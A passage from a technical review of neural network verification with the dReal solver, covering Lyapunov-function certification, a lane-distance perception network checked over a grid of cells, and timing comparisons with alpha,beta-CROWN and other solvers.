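Liu and colleagues also say that this system is stable from every starting state. This is not true of the printed equations, which have a second equilibrium at x₁ = −50, x₂ = 25, x₃ = −200, x₄ = 100, x₉ = 25 and x₁₀ = 50, with the other variables at zero. This equilibrium lies far outside the boxes they checked, so it does not invalidate the certified regions.

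Their largest example is a system of ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators with 20 state variables. Each oscillator has its own Lyapunov network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. Verifying the system in parts took 46,611 seconds in total, or about 78 minutes per oscillator. They consider a system of this size too large to verify in a single query.

| Study | System | State variables | Hidden layers × width | Delta | dReal time (s) | Outcome |
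|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Valid to distance 6 |
| Chang and colleagues | Path following | 2 | 1 × 6 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Disputed |
| Chang and colleagues | Ducted fan | 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.01 | 50.84 | Passed relaxed conditions |
| Chang and colleagues | Two-link robot | 4 | 1 × 4 | 0.01 | 458.27 | Passed relaxed conditions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three systems with learned dynamics | 2 | 1 × 6 | 0.01 | Not given | Valid outside a ball |
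| Liu and colleagues | Van der Pol, low stiffness | 2 | 2 × 30 | Not given | 973 | 95.6% of domain |
| Liu and colleagues | Van der Pol, high stiffness | 2 | 2 × 30 | Not given | 442 | 85.1% of domain |
| Liu and colleagues | Two generators | 2 | 2 × 30 | Not given | 3,375 | 82.5% of domain |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten-variable system | 10 | 1 layer, width not given | Not given | 356 | Smaller region than a quadratic function |
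| Liu and colleagues | Ten coupled oscillators | 20 | 3 × 10 for each oscillator | Not given | 46,611 | Certified in parts |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten-variable system, −10 to 10 | 10 | None (quadratic) | Not given | Over 43,200 | No answer |

With two state variables, a Lyapunov network of 60 neurons took between 7 and 56 minutes, while dReal checked the 1,000-neuron car controller in under a minute. Some of the difference comes from bisection, which runs several queries, whereas the car's time is for a single query. Lyapunov queries probably also take longer because they contain the network's gradient, which is harder to bound than a controller's output.

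## A perception network checked region by region

A network that takes images as input has one input per pixel, so even a 16 by 16 image requires 256 inputs, far more than the ten variables on which dReal timed out with a quadratic function. Serrano and Warren (2019), in *Introspection Learning*, used dReal on networks with eight inputs and expected video data to be difficult for it. A year later, they and Sylla found a way to use dReal without searching over pixel values.

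The network they tested estimates a car's distance from a lane marker, using an image from a front camera. Serrano and colleagues trained another network, the generator, to draw that image from two numbers: the distance d and the yaw angle θ between the car's heading and the line. They then fed the generator's output into the estimator, which makes one network with two inputs. If G is the generator and P the estimator, the query asks for a d and a θ with

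|P(G(d, θ)) − d| ≥ 0.25.

The generator also makes it possible to state the property as a formula, because the true distance to the line is an input to the generator. Without the generator, the property would need a formula for "this picture shows a line two metres away", which nobody can write. A counterexample is a position of the car, so a program can use it without anyone looking at the picture.

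### The layers of the joined network

| Network | Layer | Outputs | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Dense | 64 | ReLU |
| Generator | Dense | 64 | ReLU |
| Generator | Transposed convolution | 256 pixels | Sigmoid |
| Estimator | Average pooling | 64 | None |
| Estimator | Dense | 64 | Tanh |
| Estimator | Output | 1 | None |

That makes 128 ReLU, 256 sigmoid and 64 tanh units, or 448 in all.

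The sigmoids are less of a burden than their number suggests. The transposed convolution arranges the 64 values from the layer before it in an 8 by 8 grid and turns each into a separate 2 by 2 patch of pixels. The estimator's pooling layer then averages the same 2 by 2 patches. If h is the value behind a patch, the average is

¼ [s(w₁h + b) + s(w₂h + b) + s(w₃h + b) + s(w₄h + b)],

where s is the sigmoid, and all patches share the same weights and bias. The 256 pixels therefore carry only 64 separate numbers. Given a range for h, interval arithmetic bounds each sigmoid exactly, and also their average if the four weights have the same sign.

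Most of the overestimation comes from the second ReLU layer, the tanh layer and the output, each of which adds up 64 values that all depend on d and θ. The car controller had only one such sum, which may be why dReal could check its 1,000 tanh neurons in under a minute but needed much longer here.

### A library that turns tensors into scalars

dReal works with single numbers, while neural networks are usually written in terms of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Serrano and colleagues bridged the gap with a C++ library. Warren and Sylla (2021), in *Automatic generation of images satisfying specified neural network classifier properties*, a patent filed in 2019, describe what seems to be an earlier version.

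Their library defines operations such as matrix multiplication once, for any type of entry. The same code can therefore evaluate the network on ordinary numbers, which is useful for testing, or build the formula from dReal's symbolic expressions. Before building the formula, the program simplifies the tensor expression, for example by removing a ReLU whose input cannot be negative.

In the patent, the unknowns are the pixels. Warren and Sylla used the system to find handwritten threes that a classifier got wrong, each differing from a correctly classified three in at most four pixels. When the generator is placed before the network, the unknowns are d and θ.

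Passing expressions through the layers in this way replaces every neuron with its expression. The formula for the joined network, written out in full, would have 64 tanh terms, 16,384 sigmoids, 16,384 second-layer ReLUs and 1,048,576 first-layer ReLUs. Sharing repeated subexpressions reduces this to 448 terms. Serrano and colleagues do not report the size of their formulas or their memory use, but they ran dReal on a machine with a terabyte of memory.

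### Four hundred cells

Serrano and colleagues divided the input region into a 20 by 20 grid and made a separate query for each cell. They give the region as d from −3 to −0.37 metres and θ from −0.03 to 0.17 radians, where negative distances are to the left of the marker. They give slightly wider limits in their results section. Each cell is about 0.13 metres by 0.01 radians (just over half a degree).

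Cells of this size suit an error bound of 0.25 metres. Interval arithmetic bounds the estimate and d separately before subtracting them, so on a cell 0.13 metres wide, even a perfect estimator with exact bounds appears to be off by up to 0.13 metres. That is below 0.25 metres, so dReal could prove the cell without splitting it. On the whole region, the apparent error would be 2.63 metres. The real estimator is imperfect and its bounds are loose, so its cells need further splitting.

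Of the 400 cells, 218 were proved, 56 had counterexamples and 126 remained undecided. The counterexamples lay near the marker at negative yaw angles and close to three metres from it at positive ones.

The 55% figure is the proved share of the region's area, not the estimator's accuracy. Depending on the undecided cells, the share of cells with no error of 0.25 metres or more could be between 55% and 86%. Even in a cell with a counterexample, the error may be below 0.25 metres across most of the cell.

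### What 208 hours means per cell

The whole grid took 208.43 hours, with at most five cells running at once. Serrano and colleagues do not say whether this is elapsed time or the sum over all cells. They convert it to "approximately 8.5 days", which suggests elapsed time, since there is little reason to express a sum of parallel runs in days.

| Reading of 208.43 hours | Total solver time | Average per cell | Elapsed time |
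|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1,042 hours | Up to 2.6 hours | 8.7 days |
| Sum over cells | 208 hours | 31 minutes | At least 1.7 days |

With 400 cells in the queue, five processes would have been busy for most of the run, so on the first reading the average should be close to 2.6 hours. The paper shows individual cell times only as colours on a heat map.

The times behind either average vary widely, because counterexamples took less time than proofs. dReal can stop at the first box that satisfies the query, but for a proof it must eliminate every box in the cell, including those where the error is just under 0.25 metres. Some counterexamples needed no solver, because Serrano and colleagues first ran the network at the centre of each cell, and an error that was too large there settled the cell. There is also a selection effect, since a cell whose only violations are hard to find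 may end up undecided instead of counting as a slow counterexample.

In earlier experiments, Serrano and Warren trained tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to land a simulated spacecraft, and gave dReal ten seconds per query to find states where the network steers away from the landing zone. For ordinary networks, dReal returned such a state in 68% of queries, proved in 6% that none existed, and timed out in 26%. Training that included dReal's counterexamples improved the networks, with counterexamples falling to 42% of queries and proofs rising to 24%. Timeouts also rose, to 34%, probably because fewer queries had an easy counterexample to end the search.

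### What "undecided" means

dReal itself answers unsat or delta-sat, so the third outcome must come from the program around it. There are two ways it could arise. dReal may run out of time, or it may answer delta-sat with a point that turns out not to violate the property. In their earlier work, Serrano and Warren treated such a spurious answer like a failed search. The 2020 paper gives neither the delta nor a time limit, and does not divide the 126 cells by cause.

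Most of the 126 cells probably timed out. If delta was 0.001, the default, and the neurons were substituted away, a spurious point must have an error between 0.249 and 0.25 metres. dReal can return such a point for a cell without real violations only if the cell's largest error falls in that one-millimetre band, which is unlikely to happen in almost a third of the grid. A much larger delta would weaken this argument. If all 126 cells hit the same time limit, that limit was at most about eight hours.

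A cell that timed out needs more time or a finer grid, while a spurious answer needs a smaller delta.

### What the grid gains

dReal splits boxes anyway, so dividing the region in advance does not greatly reduce the total work. Its main benefit is in the answers. This property is false somewhere in the region, so a single query over all of it would have ended with one counterexample and proved nothing. The grid gave 218 proofs and 56 counterexamples in different places. Neighbouring cells share their edges, so the proofs join up without gaps.

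The queries for different cells can also run in parallel, like the separate queries for each wrong class of a classifier. Serrano and colleagues checked at most five cells at a time on a 24-core machine, and they do not explain this limit.

The spacecraft has eight inputs, so dividing each into twenty parts would make over 25 billion cells. Serrano and Warren instead divided the input space by hand, skipping regions where no example could exist.

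### A third input for broken lines

In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a diagonal gap of varying width to the lane marker in about half the training images and let the generator learn a third input, z, that controls the gap. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each training image into a value of z and the generator redraws the image from d, θ and z. The query includes the generator but not the encoder.

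The encoder had to be small, with hidden layers of eight and two neurons. With a larger encoder, z also picked up information about the car's position, so changing z could move the line in the picture while the supposedly true distance stayed the same.

The original estimator could not handle the gaps. Its replacement applies a 3 by 3 convolution with 36 tanh outputs after the pooling layer, followed by 32 more tanh neurons and a sigmoid output. The joined network has 128 ReLU, 257 sigmoid and 68 tanh units.

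| | Two inputs | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear units | 448 | 453 |
| Range of d (m) | −3 to −0.37 | −1 to −0.75 |
| Range of θ (radians) | −0.03 to 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.2 |
| Range of z | None | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Error bound | 0.25 m | 0.5 |
| Cells | 20 × 20 = 400 | 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 |
| Proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

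The estimator, the region, the error bound and the cell size all changed when the third input was added, and the paper gives no total time for this experiment. The smaller undecided share therefore does not show that the third input added little computation.

The 88 counterexamples are surprising because the distances in this region span only 0.25 metres. If the bound of 0.5 is also in metres, an estimator that always output −0.875 would pass in every cell, yet the trained one failed in over a third of them. The yaw range is more than twice as wide as before, which may be part of the reason. The estimator's sigmoid output also has to be scaled to a distance, and the paper does not give the formula.

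Choosing a range for z is harder than choosing one for d, because z has no physical unit. Training of this kind usually pulls z towards a standard normal distribution. If it did so here, the range from −0.1 to 0.1 covers only about 8% of the values z takes. A wider range would cover more, but *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that wide bounds on such variables make the verifier check many images that the real system would never produce.

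### Proofs about generated images

The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. As d and θ vary, these images form a two-dimensional surface in the 256-dimensional space of possible images. A real image with a shadow, another car or a wet road lies outside this surface, so the proofs don't apply to it. The generator can also draw the line in the wrong place. A counterexample may then be due to an error in the generator, and a proof may cover the wrong images.

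Serrano and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 driving-simulator images that were cropped, reduced to black and white, and shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The structural similarity between the originals and the generator's versions was 0.823, where 1 means identical. This score measures typical quality, but a guarantee about real images would need a limit on the worst case.

With such a limit, one could tighten the error bound to cover the difference, as with rounding errors. But a line drawn one pixel off to the side can turn some pixels from black to white, and a margin for changes that large would be too wide to be useful.

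Later work has measured the gap between generated and real images but has not closed it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) computes how far each training image is from the nearest image its generator can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports more faithful images than earlier generators, but still has no formal guarantee relating them to real camera images. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the generator's weights from the geometry of the camera and the object instead of learning them. This removes the training error, but the proof still depends on the geometric model being correct.

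A generator joined to a distance estimator is now also a standard benchmark, with larger images than in the dReal queries here. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set with five inputs and images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. dReal did not take part. The two best tools each settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12, under rules that cap the combined time limits of a benchmark at six hours. Each query covers only a small range of inputs, so the task is easier than mapping a whole region.

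## Timed comparisons with other verifiers

No published study appears to have run dReal on the standard robustness benchmarks, which test whether a classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to every pixel of an image. The closest substitute is the handwritten-digit test that Grundt and colleagues ran with iSAT. The best timed comparison comes from control, where Li and colleagues trained Lyapunov networks and controllers for several systems, then checked the same conditions with both dReal and alpha,beta-CROWN. The latter is a neural network verifier that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and they extended it to handle a network's derivatives.

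### Seconds against hours

Each check tests, on a box of states, the condition described earlier, that V decreases where its value is between two levels c₁ and c₂. V is a network that ends in a sigmoid, so its values lie between 0 and 1. The controller is a second network, which ends in a tanh scaled to the largest force or torque the system allows. The Lie derivative therefore contains the gradient of V, the output of the controller and the dynamics of the system.

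| System | Box (± each state variable) | dReal (s) | alpha,beta-CROWN (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 6, 8.5 | 39,265.21 | 3.94 | 9,966 |
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 27.6, 9.6 | 359.27 | 3.00 | 120 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 30, 120 | 1,479.55 | 3.64 | 406 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 27.6, 69.6 | 1,709.19 | 3.94 | 434 |
| Path tracking, large input limit | 12, 12 | 113.72 | 3.77 | 30 |
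| Path tracking, small input limit | 9.6, 7.2 | 142.20 | 3.67 | 39 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4.8, 3.6, 13.2, 13.2 | No answer | 76,443 | – |

dReal took between 30 and about 10,000 times as long as alpha,beta-CROWN, although Li and colleagues give the lower figure as 40. Nearly all of the variation comes from dReal, whose slowest time is 345 times its fastest, while alpha,beta-CROWN always took between three and four seconds. Such constant times suggest that alpha,beta-CROWN spent most of each run starting up, so the ratios mainly reflect how hard each query was for dReal. Each time comes from a single example, not an average over several networks.

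The paper and its appendix do not give the network sizes, dReal's delta, its time limit or the machine it ran on, and refer readers to the code for such settings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how large a network dReal can handle. Because the time limit is not given, the "no answer" result on the cart-pole does not establish a minimum run time. The paper and appendix do name the hardware used for alpha,beta-CROWN, an Nvidia 5090 with 32 GB of memory.

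dReal needed almost eleven hours for the Van der Pol oscillator, even though its box is the smallest of the six. One possible reason is that the set excluded around the equilibrium is also the smallest, with an area of only 0.015. If that set is roughly round, its radius is about 0.07, and V falls very slowly so close to the equilibrium. This can't be the whole explanation, because the check for the pendulum with large torque excludes a set 24 times as large and still took dReal 25 minutes. Eleven hours is also not typical of the oscillator itself, since dReal needed at most 973 seconds for the networks that Liu and colleagues trained for it without a controller.

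Even with alpha,beta-CROWN, verification was only partial for systems with six state variables. For a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, Li and colleagues checked the band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.21, which took 104,614 seconds, or 29 hours. This proves that a motion starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set, but not that it reaches the equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported 209,504 seconds for a band only 0.00001 wide. For the rest of the quadrotor's region, and for two other systems with six state variables, they searched for counterexamples by gradient methods and found none, which is evidence, but not proof, that none exist.

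### Why a line beats an interval

alpha,beta-CROWN uses bound propagation. On a given box, it encloses each tanh between two straight lines, one above the curve and one below. It then substitutes these lines into one another, working back from the output to the inputs, until the output itself lies between two linear functions of the inputs. Only at the end does it insert the range of the inputs.

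The two-neuron network from the first section, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [−1, 1], shows what this gains. Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 1.7256. For a linear bound, take the tangent to tanh(2x) at x = 0.5 and the tangent to tanh(x) at x = −0.5:

tanh(2x) ≤ 0.3416 + 0.8399x,

tanh(x) ≥ −0.0689 + 0.7864x.

Both hold on the whole box. Subtracting the second from the first gives

f(x) ≤ 0.4105 + 0.0535x ≤ 0.4640.

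That is below 0.5, so one step proves the property on the entire region. Splitting with interval bounds took seven boxes.

The gain comes from the terms in x. One neuron contributes 0.8399x and the other −0.7864x, and these nearly cancel because x is the same variable in both. The interval for tanh(2x), [−0.964, 0.964], has no term in x, so this cancellation can't happen.

The bound depends on the choice of lines. If each line instead passes through the far end of its curve, the bound is about 0.60 and the verifier has to split the region once. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to adjustable parameters in these lines, which it tunes to tighten the bound.

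Linear bounds also improve faster as boxes shrink. On [0.25, 0.5], the maximum of f is 0.2995. The interval bound is 0.5167, while a linear bound using the tangent to tanh(2x) at the midpoint is 0.3222. On the right half of that box, the bounds are 0.4032 and 0.3049. Halving the box cuts the interval bound's excess roughly in half, from 0.217 to 0.104, and the linear bound's excess to about a quarter, from 0.0227 to 0.0054. The linear bound's excess falls faster because the gap between a smooth curve and its tangent shrinks in proportion to the square of the box's width.

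For the harder threshold of 0.31, this reduces the number of boxes from 37 to 7. The comparison slightly understates dReal's performance, because dReal also prunes boxes and can settle both thresholds by pruning alone. But pruning is less effective with more inputs, as the ten-input example showed.

### Lines for derivatives and products

A Lyapunov query also needs bounds on the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z). A verifier could build these from its existing bounds for tanh and for squares, but Li and colleagues found the result too loose in practice, so they bound the derivative directly. Its graph is bell-shaped, curving downwards between about z = −0.66 and z = 0.66 and upwards elsewhere. Where it curves downwards, a tangent bounds it from above and the chord between the endpoints bounds it from below. Where it curves upwards, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound.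 If the input range includes a point where the curvature changes sign, the bounds combine these methods, with tangents drawn from an endpoint where necessary.

Linear bounds are still loose for products of two varying quantities, such as those in the Lie derivative, unless both quantities vary little. A linear lower bound on a product can be off by 0.01 when both factors have ranges of width 0.1, and by 1 when the widths are 1. Li and colleagues say these products are why their verifier struggles with more state variables. Its time rose from under four seconds with two state variables to 21 hours with four, a factor of about 20,000.

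### Where the speed-up comes from

alpha,beta-CROWN differs from dReal here in its hardware, its bounds and its way of finding c₁ and c₂. Li and colleagues did not test these separately, so their shares can only be estimated.

Li and colleagues adjust the levels within a single run instead of finding them by bisection. For example, if the program finds a counterexample where V = 0.985, it lowers c₂ to just below 0.985 and continues. The boxes it has already proved stay proved, because lowering c₂ or raising c₁ only removes states from the claim.

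Bisection needs ten queries to locate a level between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, so it needs about twenty for both levels. If every query took equally long, avoiding bisection would save a factor of 20. That would explain most of the 30-fold difference in path tracking, but leave a factor of about 500 unexplained for the Van der Pol oscillator. If dReal received the final levels from the start, bisection would explain none of the gap, and the paper does not say whether it did. In the instructions for their code, Li and colleagues start their own verifier from levels estimated during training, so that verifier may have made only small adjustments too.

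The GPU's contribution is harder to estimate. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in their tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, that the verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The published pseudocode for dReal's method processes them one at a time. A GPU takes longer to process ten thousand boxes than one, so the gain is smaller than the batch size, but a factor of a hundred or more seems plausible.

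Linear bounds can work with wider boxes than interval bounds. As a rough example, suppose the property holds by a margin of 0.01 throughout a region with sides of length 1. If an interval bound's excess equals the box's width and a linear bound's excess equals the square of that width, interval bounds need boxes 0.01 wide, while linear bounds need boxes only 0.1 wide.

| State variables | Boxes with interval bounds | Boxes with linear bounds | Ratio |
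|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On these assumptions, the GPU and the linear bounds could each contribute a factor of around a hundred with two state variables, and together they would account for even the Van der Pol ratio. With four state variables, the GPU's factor stays about the same, but the linear bounds' factor is squared. So the bounds are probably the main reason that alpha,beta-CROWN finished the cart-pole and dReal did not. A dReal user who fixes the levels in advance and runs many boxes on separate processors would recover some of the difference on small problems, but not the part due to the linear bounds.

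A more controlled experiment would run alpha,beta-CROWN without a GPU and give both programs the same fixed levels. It could also turn on dReal's polytope contractor, which replaces constraints with linear ones. If that option removed much of the difference in running time, users could get part of the speedup without changing solvers.

### What alpha,beta-CROWN now accepts

In their appendix, Li and colleagues wrote that alpha,beta-CROWN can in principle handle "all cases" that a solver such as dReal can. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues uses the safer wording "many cases". It lists exp, log, square roots, powers, division, sin, cos, tan, atan, tanh, sigmoid, softmax and convolutions as supported operations. dReal lacks sigmoid and convolutions, but it accepts inverse sine and inverse cosine, which are not in the tutorial's table. In principle, any function can be added to alpha,beta-CROWN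 once someone works out lines that bound it.

The user writes the whole expression as a program in PyTorch, a neural network library. The verifier turns the program into a computation graph, in which elementary operations can reuse earlier results. This avoids the choice between neuron variables and substitution. With two hidden layers of 30 neurons, the graph contains 60 tanh operations, as in the neuron-variable encoding, but the verifier splits only the two inputs, as in the substituted encoding. For a Lyapunov function, the verifier adds the chain rule's operations to the graph and bounds them in the same way.

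Properties can combine inequalities with "and" and "or". The verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, so a condition on a level set is rewritten to require that, at every state in the box, V decreases, is above c₂, or is below c₁.

The splitting rule can also depend on the property being verified. alpha,beta-CROWN has a widest-first rule like dReal's, but Li and colleagues often prefer one that multiplies each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. Suppose the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the widths of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 10. The widest-first rule splits x₂, which can change the bound by at most 1, while the weighted rule splits x₁, which can change it by 3. Changing an input's units doesn't affect which input the weighted rule splits.

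Before splitting anything, the program uses gradient search to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with a single pass of bound propagation, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. These two steps settle easy queries. A counterexample from the search is an actual input on which the program has evaluated the property, so it isn't spurious in the way a delta-sat answer can be. The program returns "unknown" if it runs out of time, as it does when a property holds with no margin. dReal's tolerance still guarantees an answer in that case.

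### Tolerances and rounding

A proof from alpha,beta-CROWN is not always as strong as an unsat answer from dReal. One difference lies in how users handle the equilibrium. In a discrete-time example in the tutorial, Li and colleagues ask the verifier to prove that

V(next state) − 0.9 V(current state) < 0.000001.

The right side has a small number because the left side is zero at the equilibrium. This weakens the result slightly, since V is certain to fall only where it is at least 0.00001. An unsat answer from dReal has no such tolerance, but the user has to exclude a set around the equilibrium instead, as Li and colleagues do in their continuous-time checks with both programs.

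The tools also differ in how they round. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* points out that few efficient verifiers deal rigorously with floating-point arithmetic. dReal rounds its intervals outwards, so they still contain the true values. PyTorch rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, which can put a computed bound slightly on the wrong side of the true one. With 32-bit numbers, a single rounding near 1 is off by at most about 0.00000006, and the errors add up over thousands of operations. They matter if a property holds by a margin of only a millionth, but are harmless if the margin is 0.01.

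A user could find c₁ and c₂ with alpha,beta-CROWN and then run one dReal query with those levels, provided the network is small enough for dReal to finish.

### Discrete time

A Lyapunov function V for a discrete-time system must satisfy V(f(x)) < V(x), where f(x) is the next state, so no derivatives are needed. The query contains V twice, and interval arithmetic bounds each occurrence separately, which can make the bound on their difference very loose. If V(x) = x on [1, 2] and f(x) = 0.9x, interval arithmetic puts V(f(x)) between 0.9 and 1.8 and V(x) between 1 and 2, so their difference could be as high as 0.8. A linear bound combines the two terms into 0.9x − x = −0.1x, which is at most −0.1.

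Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, look for the states from which a system reaches its equilibrium without leaving a safe set. They start from a certified ellipsoid around the equilibrium, defined by a quadratic function, and extend it with a neural network trained on a discrete-time version of Zubov's equation. The equation's exact solution is below 1 at precisely the states they are looking for, because its formula sums, along each trajectory, a term that becomes infinite outside the safe set.

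They name alpha,beta-CROWN and dReal as tools for the checks, and each suits a different step. The first step's query about the ellipsoid involves only a quadratic function and the system's equations, and dReal handled similar queries for Liu and colleagues within seconds when the region was small. The second step compares a network's value at one state with its value at the next, where bound propagation has the advantage.

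### Other routes to smooth networks

*Verisig* (2018) analyzed systems controlled by neural networks before bound propagation tools could handle them. It treats the sigmoid s(z) as a solution of the differential equation ds/dz = s(1 − s), so a neuron's output is the final value of that solution. *Verisig* uses this to rewrite the whole network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with discrete switches, and joins it to the model of the machine being controlled. An existing tool for hybrid systems then computes which states the combined system can reach.

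cvc5 and MathSAT are general-purpose SMT solvers that accept exponentials and handle them by adding linear constraints, such as tangents, as needed during the search. With a limit of one hour per query, cvc5 finished none of 60 robustness queries on sigmoid and tanh networks that had nine inputs and predicted the temperature and torque of an electric motor. MathSAT succeeded consistently only on the smallest networks, with one hidden layer of 16 neurons or two layers of 16 and 8, and those successes seem to have been on sigmoid networks. The tanh networks used the formula with four exponentials, which may have made them harder.

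The same solvers did far better on ReLU networks. cvc5, MathSAT, Z3 and Yices2 each solved at least 26 of 30 queries, and the best solved 29. Because the data and architectures were the same, the difference indicates that much of the difficulty comes from the exponential.

Linear constraints alone do not make smooth networks easy to verify. MathSAT and cvc5 add these constraints one at a time during a general logical search, whereas bound propagation computes bounds for a whole network in one pass.

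None of this shows that dReal would have done better on the motor networks. Its closest published results are for the simulated spacecraft's networks, which had eight inputs. dReal proved few properties of those networks, though Serrano and Warren gave it only ten seconds per query.
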